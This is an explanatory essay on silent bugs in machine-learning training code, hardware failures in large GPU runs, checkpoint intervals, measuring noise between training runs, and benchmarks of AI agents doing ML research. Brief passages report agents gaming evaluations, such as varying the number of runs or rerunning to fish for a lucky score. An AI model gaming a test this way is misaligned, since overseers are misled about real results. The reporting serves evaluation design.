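A small run can also favour the wrong idea because of a bug in its code. An engineer will notice a bug that crashes the program, but a silent bug raises no error and shows only as a worse or misleading result, so the engineer may act on that result without suspecting that anything is wrong.

Anyone could confirm the Django username fault within a second, because the correct behaviour was clear. A training run may take days to produce a result, and nobody knows beforehand exactly what the loss should be. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) explains that a crash is an obvious failure in any program, but silent bugs are hard to find automatically because the correct output depends on the operation, its inputs and the surrounding code. Someone therefore has to design a test for each case.

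Silent bugs are also common. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 1,000 fixed bugs in four deep-learning frameworks, and 24.3% of those bugs produced incorrect results without a crash. The study included only bugs that somebody had noticed, so the true share is probably higher.

### A mask that leaks the answer

Suppose the engineer with the new layer trains a model that uses it, and the loss reaches 0.4 after 1,000 steps, while earlier models needed 10,000 steps to reach 3.3. The typical probability the model gives to the correct token has risen from about 4% to 67%, an implausibly large improvement.

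To save time, the training program computes the predictions at every position in a passage together, so the attention code needs a mask that hides later tokens from each prediction. In "the cat sat on the mat", the model has to predict "on" from "the cat sat", so the mask should hide "on" and everything after it. If the mask begins one position too late, the model can copy the answer.

A faulty mask is only one possible explanation:

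| Explanation | Cheapest test | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| The new layer really is that good | Have the model write a few passages | The writing is far better than that of earlier models |
| The validation text is also in the training data | Measure the loss on newly written text | The loss on the new text is much higher |
| The program scores the model on a token it has already read | Print one row of inputs and targets | The two rows are identical, instead of one position apart |
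| The mask lets the model see later tokens | Change one token and compare the outputs | Outputs at earlier positions change |

For the last test, the engineer switches off any randomness, runs the model on a ten-token passage, then changes only the tenth token and runs it again. The first nine outputs should stay the same, because they must not depend on the tenth token. If any of them changes, the model is using later tokens to compute earlier outputs. Duplicated text and misaligned targets would not cause this, so a change points to the mask. The test takes seconds on an ordinary processor and doesn't need a trained model.

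The engineer can then test a single layer. A mask that starts one position late changes only the ninth output, while a missing mask changes all nine. In PyTorch, a common library for training models, the fix could be as small as changing `diagonal=2` to `diagonal=1` in the line that builds the mask. The engineer reruns the test and keeps it for future layers. But the old checkpoints are useless because the model in them has learned to copy instead of predict. The engineer has to train again and discard any comparison that used them.

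The implausibly low loss made this bug easy to suspect. Suppose the mask fails at only one position in a hundred, perhaps where the program joins two pieces of text. If the model predicts those tokens perfectly and the others as before, the loss falls from 3.30 to about 3.27. The engineer had hoped the new layer would lower the loss by that same 0.03, so they have little reason to look for a bug.

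### Checks that don't rely on the loss

*torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) is a library of 18 quick tests of this kind that run on a single batch of data. One test replaces an example in the batch and checks that the outputs for the others stay the same. Gwardys planted silent bugs in 191 models he had not used while developing the library. The library detected 78% of them, compared with 48% for a tool that monitors training for symptoms such as vanishing gradients. It also found real faults, including published models that ignored their attention mask.

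Real bugs were much harder to detect before training than planted ones. Gwardys examined 28 PyTorch bugs from Stack Overflow and 18 silent training errors from another collection. Only three in each group were of a kind that a test before training could detect. Many of the others involve parts of training that a single batch doesn't exercise, such as communication between GPUs.

Wen and colleagues at Amazon built a system that checks far more of the process, from the training data to the finished model. They compare each part with a reference that the code under test did not produce, such as the model's official files or an independent calculation. They report 61 problems across five recently released models and three training frameworks. Of these, 32 were silent, and at least 16 of the silent ones occurred in runs that passed every check for stable training.

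One of these problems affected gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The loading code swapped the rows and columns of some of its parameter matrices. The matrices were square, so their dimensions still matched and nothing crashed. Training began at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48. The loss then fell, and the run passed the checks for stable training because they didn't include the starting value. An engineer who knew to expect about 1.48 would have noticed the problem at once.

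In another case, the program stored parameters in bf16, a 16-bit number format that saves memory but keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bf16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so a parameter changed by about 0.000005 rounds back to its old value. The loss looked normal, but 92% of the sampled parameters that a training step should have changed stayed the same.

An AI agent runs most of Amazon's checks. It reads the records of a failed run, proposes a cause and picks the test that needs the fewest resources to rule that cause out. In one case, a run on eight machines stopped because it had requested hundreds of gigabytes of memory. The agent reproduced the error on one machine in about three minutes, which ruled out communication between machines as the cause. It then traced the problem in the code to an attention operation whose memory use grew faster than the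 text length. A formula for the operation's memory use exactly matched all 16 memory requests in the logs.

Fifty of the 61 diagnoses identified the responsible code. This is good evidence that agents can help debug real training software, though it is the company's own account. A person approved the agent's plans and confirmed every problem, and the agent worked with fixed checks whose passing rules it could not change. The results therefore don't show how well an agent would do if it also had to work out what correct training looks like.

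### What thousands of GPUs add

The largest training runs divide each step among thousands of GPUs, which have to exchange results before any of them can continue, so one broken GPU can stop the whole run. This happens even on fairly small clusters. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a 480-GPU run that had hardware trouble almost every week, so the team kept four spare machines ready.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions, 47 planned and 419 unexpected, during 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs at Meta. That is roughly one unexpected interruption every three hours. Meta attributed about 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Yet the run spent more than 90% of its time on useful training and needed significant manual intervention only three times. Conventional automation handled the rest, so a high number of failures doesn't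 by itself mean much work for engineers or AI agents.

Meta's earlier OPT-175B model needed far more attention. A summary of the project's paper, *OPT: Open Pre-trained Transformer Language Models*, reports at least 35 manual restarts and an estimated 70 or more automatic ones in two months on 992 GPUs. *opt 175b*, a page of notes on the project, estimates that the job ran only 52–59% of the time. Meta also published the team's logbook, which is 114 pages long according to *Facebook Research's Metaseq Lab Notebook*, a forum post. Course notes titled *Infrastructure and platforms for training* describe how the team monitored the loss, abandoned its eleventh run and started a twelfth with different settings. The engineers also recorded why they made each change, to give later decisions some context.

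Some of the OPT restarts followed sudden rises in the loss. The run used FP16, a 16-bit format that can't hold numbers above 65,504 and rounds very small ones to zero. Programs that use this format usually multiply the loss by a scaling factor to keep small gradients from being rounded to zero, and lower the factor when a number overflows. In the OPT run, the factor collapsed toward zero around the times the loss diverged. The engineers went back to a checkpoint where the factor was still healthy and lowered the learning rate. Early in training, they also tightened the limit on gradient size.

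A loss spike can also come from strange data or a faulty machine. To tell which, an engineer could return to the checkpoint before the spike and train on the same batches with different machines. If the spike recurs at the same step, the original hardware probably didn't cause it. If it doesn't recur, the hardware may be the cause, but the result isn't conclusive because large runs rarely repeat exactly. Twenty minutes of this retraining on 16,000 GPUs would use more than 5,000 GPU-hours, while the mask test takes seconds on one processor.

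A machine can slow a training run without failing. On the Llama 3 run, a single slow GPU could hold up thousands of others, and the delay often looked like a slow network. Meta's engineers built tools that ranked the most suspicious connections, so they only had to investigate a few.

Silent data corruption is harder to trace, because a chip returns a wrong number without reporting a fault. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) lists 678 unexpected interruptions of a training job on about 32,000 GPUs at Meta. Only 37 came from silent corruption or other numerical errors, but investigations of these took from several hours to several days. The team traced all 37 to seven machines. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters, out of two trillion, had suddenly jumped by more than ten million. The engineers identified the server that held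 those parameters, then found the fault with diagnostic tools. They later built a test that runs identical training on many servers to find any that produce a different checkpoint.

Some bugs also appear only when several GPUs share the work. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) mentions a "subtle tensor parallelism bug" in training its SmolLM3 model. Tensor parallelism splits each layer across several GPUs, and each GPU should start its part from different random values. According to *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), the program gave every part the same random seed. The team noticed that the model was worse than expected only after training on a trillion tokens, and had to restart from the beginning. A test on one GPU could not have revealed the bug, because the layer would have had only one part.

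### How often to save a run

A training run that crashes loses all the work since its last checkpoint. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) describes early training jobs that lost substantial progress this way, and a later 123-billion-parameter model that lost less because the team saved more often. But saving takes time, and training may have to pause for it.

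Let *C* be the time a save takes, *M* the average time between failures and *T* the time between saves. Saving takes up about *C*/*T* of the run. A failure comes on average halfway between two saves, so it wastes *T*/2 of work, and this happens once in every *M*. The total share of time lost is therefore about

C/T + T/(2M)

This is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives the standard rule, known as Young's formula:

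T ≈ √(2 × C × M)

If failures come every 186 minutes, as in the Llama 3 run, and a save takes one minute, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 1 × 186), or about 19 minutes.

| Minutes between saves | Time spent saving | Work lost to failures | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20.0% | 1.3% | 21.3% |
| 19 | 5.3% | 5.1% | 10.4% |
| 60 | 1.7% | 16.1% | 17.8% |

The one-minute save is an assumption. Meta lost less than 10% of its time to all causes combined, so its actual saves were probably quicker or overlapped with training. If each save took six seconds, the best interval would be about six minutes and the loss about 3%.

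The calculation leaves out restart time, which becomes a serious problem on larger clusters. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes and take up to 10 minutes to recover, which could leave only 8 of every 18 minutes, or 44%, for training. Their method restarts only the group of machines with the fault while the others continue, and they report that it raises that share to 80%.

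A program can apply Young's formula without judgment, but the formula assumes that somebody notices the failure immediately. If a chip has been corrupting parameters for two days, every checkpoint from those days may be corrupted. Engineers therefore need to keep older checkpoints and decide how far back to go. The SmolLM3 team had no healthy checkpoint to return to, because the bug had been there from the first step.

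### What reported machine-learning issues leave out

A benchmark builder could try to test these skills by collecting more GitHub issues from machine-learning projects. *Rethinking Issue Resolution for AI/ML Systems* (Adnan, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what such tasks would involve. It examines 100 closed issues and their linked code changes, with 25 issues each from TensorFlow, scikit-learn, MLflow and AutoGPT. It classifies 64 of the issues as being about AI or machine learning, 18 as ordinary software issues and 18 as a mixture.

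Developers had to change something other than the project's main code in 28 of the 64 machine-learning issues (44%), compared with 17% of the ordinary issues. Most of the 28 changes concerned library versions or the environment the code runs in, and only 11 involved data, prompts or hyperparameters.

Developers also found it harder to tell whether some fixes worked. In one TensorFlow issue, repeated runs gave different results, so developers couldn't tell whether a patch improved a model's accuracy. In such cases, developers ran the code with several seeds or used statistical tests, whereas SWE-bench needs tests that reliably pass or fail. In nine issues, they struggled to scale a fix to larger data sets or to training on several machines, and some fixes that had worked in small experiments made predictions worse at the larger scale.

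Even so, most of the work was ordinary software engineering. Adnan and colleagues labelled 988 passages and actions in the discussions, and only 41 described activities specific to machine learning, such as retraining a model. The rest were steps such as reproducing a fault or reviewing code. This supports the view that skill at resolving issues is useful in machine-learning projects too. The evidence is preliminary, since the researchers studied only four projects and the labels depended on their judgment. The sample also excludes unnoticed bugs, which are the most troublesome, because nobody reports them.

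### BuggyMLE: planting bugs in working code

A benchmark builder can get around this by planting bugs. In *BuggyMLE* (Wu, Qiang and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent explores a working machine-learning repository and adds bugs wherever they seem plausible, from data loading to the final predictions. The researchers control the difficulty by setting how many files, lines and separate places in the code the agent must change.

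The altered repository is kept only if it crashes or its score falls by more than three standard deviations of the normal variation between runs. If that variation hasn't been measured, the score has to fall by at least 10%. Another agent then applies each change separately to the clean repository to distinguish real bugs from harmless edits.

The agent receives the buggy repository and can run any command, but it doesn't see the clean code or a list of bugs. A full repair must restore at least 99% of the clean repository's score. The repaired program must also still use the files that contained the bugs, so the agent can't bypass them. A language model then checks that each bug is gone.

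The resulting benchmark uses 22 old competitions from Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests. Each competition appears with 1, 5 or 10 bugs, and again in a larger repository with 23–60. The table shows how many of the 22 repositories each model fully repaired:

| Model | 1 bug | 5 bugs | 10 bugs | 23–60 bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 20 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
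| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 17 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 14 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, before training on planted bugs | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, after training on planted bugs | 16 | 5 | 4 | 0 |

The strongest models can therefore usually fix a single planted bug. The success rate falls steeply as bugs are added, partly because a repair counts only if the agent fixes every bug. An agent with an independent 80% chance of fixing each bug would fully repair about 33% of the repositories with five bugs and 11% of those with ten, close to what Opus 5.5 achieved. With ten bugs, Opus 5.5 fully repaired only three repositories but recovered 92% of the clean score on average. In research, the leftover bugs could still matter, because an engineer who sees an acceptable score has little reason to keep looking.

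All the models that Wu and colleagues examined bug by bug had more trouble with bugs that the program's own validation score did not reveal. For example, an error in numbering the labels left the validation score at 0.953 but cut the score on the hidden test data to 0.017. Wu and colleagues call only bugs of this kind "silent." The models also did worse on bugs that looked like honest mistakes. In one, the code switched the model being trained to training mode only once, before the training loop. The first validation check switched it back to evaluation mode, so part of it stopped adapting for 44 of the 45 passes through the data.

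BuggyMLE still makes debugging easier than it often is in research. It gives the agent the clean repository's score, so the agent knows that something is wrong and roughly how much better the result should be, which the engineer testing a new layer does not know. Wu and colleagues also chose repositories that run quickly and give stable results. A machine-learning practitioner judged 27 of 30 sampled bugs plausible, but Gwardys's results show that a tool can do well on planted bugs and still miss most real ones.

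### A difficulty index and a transfer to SWE-bench

Wu and colleagues also tried to predict how hard a coding benchmark is from the structure of its code. Their Code Complexity Index combines ten counts in three groups: the size of the repository, the connections between its files and the size of the fix. They take the logarithm of each count, put the counts on a common scale and average them within each group. They then chose weights that best matched published scores on eight benchmarks:

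raw index = 0.99 × fix size + 0.34 × connections − 0.64 × repository size

Finally, Wu and colleagues rescaled the index so that SWE-bench Verified, the easiest of the eight benchmarks, scores 0 and the hardest scores 1. They treat the minus sign as an adjustment for benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified, which combine large repositories with very small fixes. It doesn't mean that bugs are easier to find in large repositories.

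The index explains 95% of the variation in average scores across the eight benchmarks. Eight benchmarks are few for fitting three weights and a constant, but the index also predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fitting to within about 5 percentage points on average. As Wu and colleagues acknowledge, the index measures only the structure of the code, not its meaning. It therefore reflects the work of making a repair more than the work of discovering that one is needed. The mask bug, for example, changes a single digit, so the index would count its fix as easy, even though finding the bug could take days.

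The researchers also used planted bugs to train Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. They first trained it to imitate successful repairs by stronger models, then used reinforcement learning on repositories with increasing numbers of bugs. The model's score on SWE-bench Lite rose from 24.3% to 33.0%, although the training included no tasks from that benchmark.

Better use of tools doesn't fully explain this gain. After the imitation stage alone, the share of successful tool calls had risen from 75.5% to 95.1%, but the SWE-bench Lite score had fallen to 18.3%. Versions trained only on easy repositories (17.0%) or only on hard ones (22.0%) also scored below the original model. Training on the full range of difficulty seems to have taught the model something about debugging that carried over to ordinary software. Wu and colleagues did not test whether practice on GitHub issues would improve a model's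 debugging of machine-learning code. The trained model had mixed results when it wrote machine-learning solutions from scratch.

### Faults that benchmarks cannot include yet

No public benchmark can currently include a live fault that appears only on thousands of GPUs. On a cluster like Llama 3's, waiting for one unexpected failure would take about 51,000 GPU-hours on average, or 17 times the GPU-hours each agent gets in InnovationEval. A fair test would have to repeat the wait for every model, and the same fault might never occur twice. The few organisations that have such clusters need them for training.

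A benchmark could cause failures deliberately. Salpekar and colleagues did this to test a diagnostic program that traces a delay to its source by following the chain of GPUs waiting for one another. They caused about 1,500 failures in jobs that used hundreds of GPUs, and the program identified the right server 97.8% of the time. But this method requires knowing how to cause each failure, so it can't test whether an agent would recognise a kind of fault that nobody has seen before.

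Another option is to give agents the records of a real run and ask what went wrong. This would cost little, but the agent could not run a new experiment to distinguish between two explanations, which is how the engineer found the faulty mask. AI companies also rarely publish such records. The OPT-175B logbook is public, but it may be in current models' training data, including the engineers' conclusions. For some failures, the engineers never established the cause, so there is no known answer to grade against.

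Many faults from large runs can be reproduced on a small scale, so the gap in public benchmarks is smaller than the size of the clusters suggests. The memory error at Amazon, for example, was reproduced on a single machine. But the largest runs that Wen and colleagues recommend after their checks use 16 machines with eight GPUs each, so their results provide little evidence about faults that need thousands. AI companies could test agents on their own large runs. OpenAI already reports that agents succeed much more often at monitoring runs than at launching them, but its figures don't show how often the agents had to diagnose a fault that existing software could not handle.

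## Interpreting noisy results

Suppose the engineer with the new layer has fixed the mask and trained both models again. The model with the current layer finishes at a loss of 3.30 and the model with the new layer at 3.29. The code is now correct, but the engineer still can't tell whether the new layer helps, because training the same model with another random seed might have given a loss of 3.31 or 3.28.

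A programmer fixing a GitHub issue seldom has to deal with noisy results, because a test for a bug usually gives the same result every time it runs. Training results vary from run to run, so a research engineer has to measure that variation before drawing conclusions from a small difference.

### Why the same recipe gives different results

A recipe is everything the engineer chooses about a training run, such as the model, the data and the settings. Running the same recipe with a new seed changes both the starting parameters and the data order. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured the two effects separately on a model with 300 million parameters. The researchers trained five copies with both varied, five with only the starting parameters varied and five with only the data order varied. The standard deviations of the loss (roughly, how far a typical run lands from the average)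 were 0.0082, 0.0076 and 0.0072, respectively.

Five runs are too few to tell these three numbers apart. But if the two causes added together, varying both should have given about 0.0105. Either cause alone seems enough to produce most of the variation, because a small early difference changes every later training step. If the engineer's model varied by 0.0082, a useless layer would appear to help by 0.01 or more in about one comparison in five.

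Even two runs with the same seed can differ, because computers round numbers and GPUs don't always add them in the same order. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the 100, each 0.4 disappears in rounding and the total is 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. A GPU splits long sums among many small processors, which can finish in a different order each run.

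The test data also add error, because any test set is only a sample. To estimate this error, *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) measures one trained model's loss on each of *n* validation passages. If those losses have a standard deviation of *s*, the standard error of their average is *s*/√*n*. For a benchmark where the model answers a fraction *p* of the questions correctly, the standard error of the score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). A score of 80% on 500 questions therefore has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, not counting variation from training.

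Researchers often report only this test-set error. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a team that had ranked recipes by single scores, which assumes that a second run of the same recipe would score the same. When the team changed only the seed, the scores varied about twice as much as the usual error bar suggests. The team had been reporting differences too small for its measurements to resolve.

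Some measures vary much less between training runs than others. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports training 1.3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens with eight seeds. Benchmark accuracy varied greatly, even when every run read the data in the same order. The HellaSwag benchmark was relatively stable, as was perplexity, which is calculated directly from the loss. But the paper describes perplexity as an unreliable sign of what a model can do. An engineer may therefore have to choose between a precise measure of something less important and a noisy measure of what people care about.

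### How many runs a comparison needs

Averaging several runs reduces the noise. If single runs have a standard deviation of σ, the average of *n* runs has a standard error of

SE = σ / √n

In *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026), Prime Intellect's agents had to reach a loss of 3.28 in the NanoGPT speedrun, but a recipe counted only if its average loss over eight runs was below 3.27859. The company says this margin reduces the chance of passing by luck to roughly one in a thousand.

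We can estimate the noise from the rule. When results follow a bell curve, an average falls 3.09 standard errors or more below its true value about one time in a thousand. The margin is 0.00141, so the standard error is about 0.00141/3.09, or 0.00046. Multiplying by √8 gives a standard deviation of about 0.0013 for a single run. In *modded nanoGPT WR*, djdumpling (2026) reports similar standard deviations, about 0.0009 to 0.0015, for the recipes in a Yale class project on the speedrun's main track.

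Such a strict rule also rejects good recipes. A recipe with a true average of 3.279 meets the target, but its eight-run average would fall below the 3.27859 cutoff only about 19% of the time.

Comparing two recipes takes more runs than checking one against a fixed target, because both averages are uncertain. With *n* runs of each, the difference between the averages has a standard error of σ√(2/*n*). The engineer sets a threshold *z*\_α standard errors above zero, high enough that a useless change rarely passes it. The true difference, δ, should be another *z*\_β standard errors above that threshold, so that a real improvement usually passes. Together these require δ = (*z*\_α + *z*\_β)σ√(2/*n*), which gives

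n ≈ 2(z_α + z_β)²σ² / δ²

A common choice is to accept a useless change 5% of the time and detect a real improvement 80% of the time. If the engineer only asks whether the new recipe is better, *z*\_α is 1.645 and *z*\_β is 0.84. With σ = 0.0013, detecting a difference of 0.001 takes about 21 runs of each recipe, or 42 in all. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs.

The answer depends heavily on σ, which an engineer can't safely borrow from another project. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on three separate samples of text. The standard deviation across the samples ranged from 0.00021 to 0.00318, depending on the batch size and other settings. With only three samples, these are rough estimates, but even so the noisiest settings need far more runs:

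| Setting | σ | Runs of each recipe to detect a difference of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-billion-parameter model, steadiest settings | 0.00021 | 1 |
| NanoGPT speedrun, from Prime Intellect's rule | 0.0013 | 21 |
| 1.5-billion-parameter model, noisiest settings | 0.0032 | About 125 |
| 300-million-parameter model | 0.0082 | About 830 |

An engineer often doesn't need to detect a difference as small as 0.001. When the researchers with the 1.5-billion-parameter model compared batch sizes, the loss differed by about 0.06 between 64 and 256. All three samples of text gave the same best batch size, so a single run at each size would have been enough to find it. The engineer with the new layer was aiming for an improvement of 0.03, and one run of each model is enough to test for that even if σ is 0.0082. To find out whether the observed difference of 0.01 is real, they would need about nine runs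 of each.

### Comparing recipes on the same seeds

An engineer can save runs by testing both recipes on the same seeds. Suppose recipe A finishes with losses of 3.2812, 3.2790 and 3.2803 on three seeds, and recipe B with 3.2801, 3.2781 and 3.2793. The results overlap, but B is better by about 0.001 on each seed. The gap is consistent because a seed that is lucky for A is also lucky for B.

The variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the difference on a shared seed is

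2σ²(1 − ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the two recipes' results. If ρ is 0, sharing seeds doesn't help. If ρ is 0.8, the variance falls to a fifth, and the 21 runs of each recipe become four or five. In practice the engineer should add a few, since so few pairs give only a rough idea of how much the differences vary.

The size of ρ is hard to predict. The results for the 300-million-parameter model imply that sharing only the starting parameters gives a ρ of about 0.2, which saves little. Recipes that differ in one minor setting can have much more in common, but a new kind of layer may have different parameters, so the same seed no longer gives the two models the same start. The Yale students avoided this by requiring every change to the model to have no effect at step zero, when the new program had to produce exactly the same numbers as the old one. They introduced the rule to catch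 bugs, which had made several of their early comparisons hard to interpret.

Comparing models on shared seeds doesn't always give a clear result. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compares models trained on synthetic data before ordinary text with models trained on ordinary text alone. On three shared seeds, the synthetic data affected every category of practical tasks in the same direction. But on BLiMP, a test of grammar, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points. Someone who ran only one seed could have concluded that the synthetic data improved the model's grammar or worsened it.

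### The best of many tries

Engineers and agents usually test many changes and keep the best, which makes lucky results look like improvements. Suppose an engineer tests 20 useless changes once each, and the noise in the results has a standard deviation of 0.0013. On average, the best of the 20 will look 1.87 standard deviations better than the baseline, or about 0.0024, which is larger than many real improvements.

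| Useless changes tried | Apparent gain of the best, one run each | Apparent gain of the best, eight runs each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |
| 20 | 0.0024 | 0.0009 |
| 100 | 0.0033 | 0.0012 |
| 1,000 | 0.0042 | 0.0015 |

On the main track, djdumpling's group found that cutting 30 of the 1,440 training steps raised the loss by about 0.0038. A false improvement of 0.0024 in loss would therefore look like a saving of about 19 steps.

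To check whether the winner is really better, the engineer should rerun it on new seeds and ignore its first result, because including that result in the average would keep some of the luck. The Decoder reported that repeat runs showed two agents' speedups on the main track to be noise. The agents in InnovationEval, however, used repeat runs to look for a lucky score.

The Yale students tested their ideas in two stages. They first ran each idea once and rejected about a third for obvious faults, such as a loss 0.04 too high. They then gave the rest eight runs each. They also noticed that a change can affect the noise as well as the average. When they varied the length of the training passages, the standard deviation rose from 0.0014 to 0.0023, though they thought this might be because they had done too few runs.

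A statistical test also has to match the claim. The students' successful change was a small learned adjustment to attention. At 1,410 steps, the average loss over ten runs was 3.27865 with the adjustment and 3.28316 without it. That difference is about ten times its standard error, so the adjustment almost certainly helps. But djdumpling highlights a smaller difference, 0.00076, between the new recipe at 1,410 steps and the old one at 1,440. The post gives this difference a p-value (the chance of a result at least this extreme if there were no real difference) of about 0.0014, but the post's averages and standard deviations imply a p-value nearer 0.1. The 0.0014 fits a test of whether the new recipe's true average is below 3.28, which is all the contest requires.

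### Prime Intellect's 153 runs

Prime Intellect's study is the largest public test of how agents handle this kind of noise. The company ran 153 autonomous attempts with 18 models on the version of the speedrun that counts training steps. Each attempt had eight H200 GPUs and no internet access, and the longest lasted more than eight days. The agents knew that a method better than their 3,290-step starting program existed, but not what it was.

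To claim a record, an agent had to train its recipe eight times on fixed seeds, and a program it couldn't edit checked the average. In earlier experiments, agents had exploited the test by varying the number of runs. Fixing the seeds meant that an agent couldn't resubmit the same recipe in the hope of getting luckier seeds.

Prime Intellect scored each agent by the share it had cut of the 690 steps between the starting program and the best human claim. The table shows the best attempt for seven of the models:

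| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Final steps | Days of work | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 53.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 | 39.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 35.9% |
| Grok 4.5 | 3,160 | 3,120 | 2.7 | 24.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 | 8.1% |

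The company acknowledges that these scores are also noisy. After 24 hours, two attempts by the same model with the same scaffold were typically about 54 steps apart, so the 35-step gap between Fable 5 and Opus 5 at that point could easily be luck. The company also started at least three attempts for most models, compared them after about 24 hours and continued only the most promising. A typical gap of 54 steps implies a standard deviation of about 48, so the best of three attempts would on average be about 40 steps better than a typical one. This selection makes every model look better, and the effect is slightly larger for models with more attempts.

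Fable 5 worked for about three times as long as Opus 5, which accounts for some of its final lead. But when Prime Intellect compared the models at equal time, equal numbers of experiments and equal amounts of generated text, Fable 5 and Opus 5 led in all three comparisons. The difference of roughly 500 steps between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 is too large to be noise, though the exact order in the middle of the table means little.

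Prime Intellect's instructions gave a slightly high estimate of the noise. In 62 of about 100 attempts, the agent measured the noise itself, and these attempts were concentrated among the best results. In 42, the agent also discovered that the same recipe on the same seed gives slightly different losses because of the GPUs, which Prime Intellect had deliberately left out of the instructions. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds. An agent that knows the size of both can compare recipes on a shared seed and detect smaller improvements with the same number of runs, and several agents redesigned their tests to do so.

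Measuring the noise may not have caused those attempts to succeed, since stronger models are probably better at many things. But it is clearly useful in a contest where many improvements are smaller than the noise.

### What the agents did with negative results

Prime Intellect reported that most of the models had similar ideas and differed mainly in how they ran and interpreted experiments. Weaker models gave up on a whole family of methods after a bad result on one seed. They also treated their own crashes as evidence against an idea and discarded gains too small to set a record on their own. Grok 4.5 twice abandoned row normalization, a useful change to the optimizer, because of scaling bugs in its own code.

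An agent can easily miss real improvements this way. Suppose a change really lowers the loss by 0.001, and the agent runs it and the baseline once each, on different seeds. With σ = 0.0013, the change will look worse than the baseline about 29% of the time. If the agent keeps only changes that pass the 5% threshold, it will discard this one about 86% of the time. It can then spend days testing good ideas and conclude that none of them work.

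The strongest models now handle noisy results well. They tested borderline changes with three seeds instead of one, and used eight only when their estimate of the noise suggested the extra runs were worthwhile. After adding a change, they removed older changes one at a time to see which still helped. When Kimi K3 added a new normalization step, it found that two components that had contributed to its previous record no longer helped, and deleted them.

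The models also treated a negative result as a fact about one recipe, which might not hold after the recipe changed. Opus 5 returned to an optimizer setting it had already tuned and set a new record with it. When Fable 5 could no longer improve the program by changing one setting at a time, it tried pairs of changes that hurt separately but helped together. One late retest saved 31 steps.

Some agents also worked out why an experiment had failed before rejecting the idea. Kimi K3 tried an optimizer called SOAP and got a loss of 4.79, compared with about 3.31 for the usual optimizer. It reproduced the failure on a tiny mathematical problem and found that SOAP's updates pointed almost at right angles to the gradient. After the agent fixed its bug, the loss fell to 3.57. This was still worse than the usual optimizer, so the agent rejected SOAP.

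In another case, Kimi K3 used a simulation to find settings that looked better in theory, then tried them in one training run. The loss rose from 3.2868 to 3.2890. If the two runs used different seeds, a difference of about 0.002 is only slightly more than one standard deviation, which is weak evidence against the new settings. The evidence is much stronger if they used the same seed. Readers can't tell which case applies unless the log records the seeds along with the losses.

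Agents can also misread complete records. In its May 2026 experiments, Prime Intellect asked Claude to compare its own work with Codex's. Claude reported that Codex had never repeated a result on several seeds. Codex had done so, but Claude missed those files because their names had a different ending. Agents at that time also kept adding components and rarely checked whether the old ones still helped. When Claude did check thoroughly, it saved about 20 steps by removing harmful components. By August, the best models were doing such checks after every addition.

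No attempt at the speedrun produced a fundamentally new method, and the successful changes all resembled published ones. Prime Intellect can't tell whether this reflects the models' abilities or the contest itself. It also isn't convinced that methods from such a small contest would be useful in training large models. The contest makes noise unusually easy to manage, because runs are short, the target is a single number and the instructions mention the noise.

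### Gains that disappear on new data

Repeating a run on new seeds can't show that a method won only because it suits the validation set, since it will suit that set on every seed. If 100 methods all have a true accuracy of 80%, the best could score about 83% on a validation set of 1,000 examples. The false gain is usually smaller because similar methods tend to make the same mistakes.

Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam*, a September 2026 benchmark of 29 machine-learning research tasks, tests whether improvements in the scores an agent sees are real. The agent has up to 24 hours for each task and can submit as many solutions as it wants, getting a validation score each time. Whenever a submission has the best validation score so far, the benchmark also scores it on hidden test data, and the agent never sees that result.

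The tasks use different measures, from accuracy to speed, so Bespoke Labs converts each score to a reward. A trivial solution usually gets 0 and a strong reference solution 0.5. For measures with a known maximum, the reward depends on how many times the agent halves the remaining error, compared with the reference. Suppose the trivial solution has 60% accuracy, the reference 80% and the agent 90%. The reference halves the error once, from 40% to 20%, and the agent halves it twice, from 40% to 10%, so the agent's progress relative to the reference, *u*, is 2. Its reward is *u*/(1 + *u*), or about 0.67.

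The main score also rewards finding a good solution early. It is the average hidden-test reward over the run, weighted by time:

AUARC = Σ rᵢΔtᵢ / T

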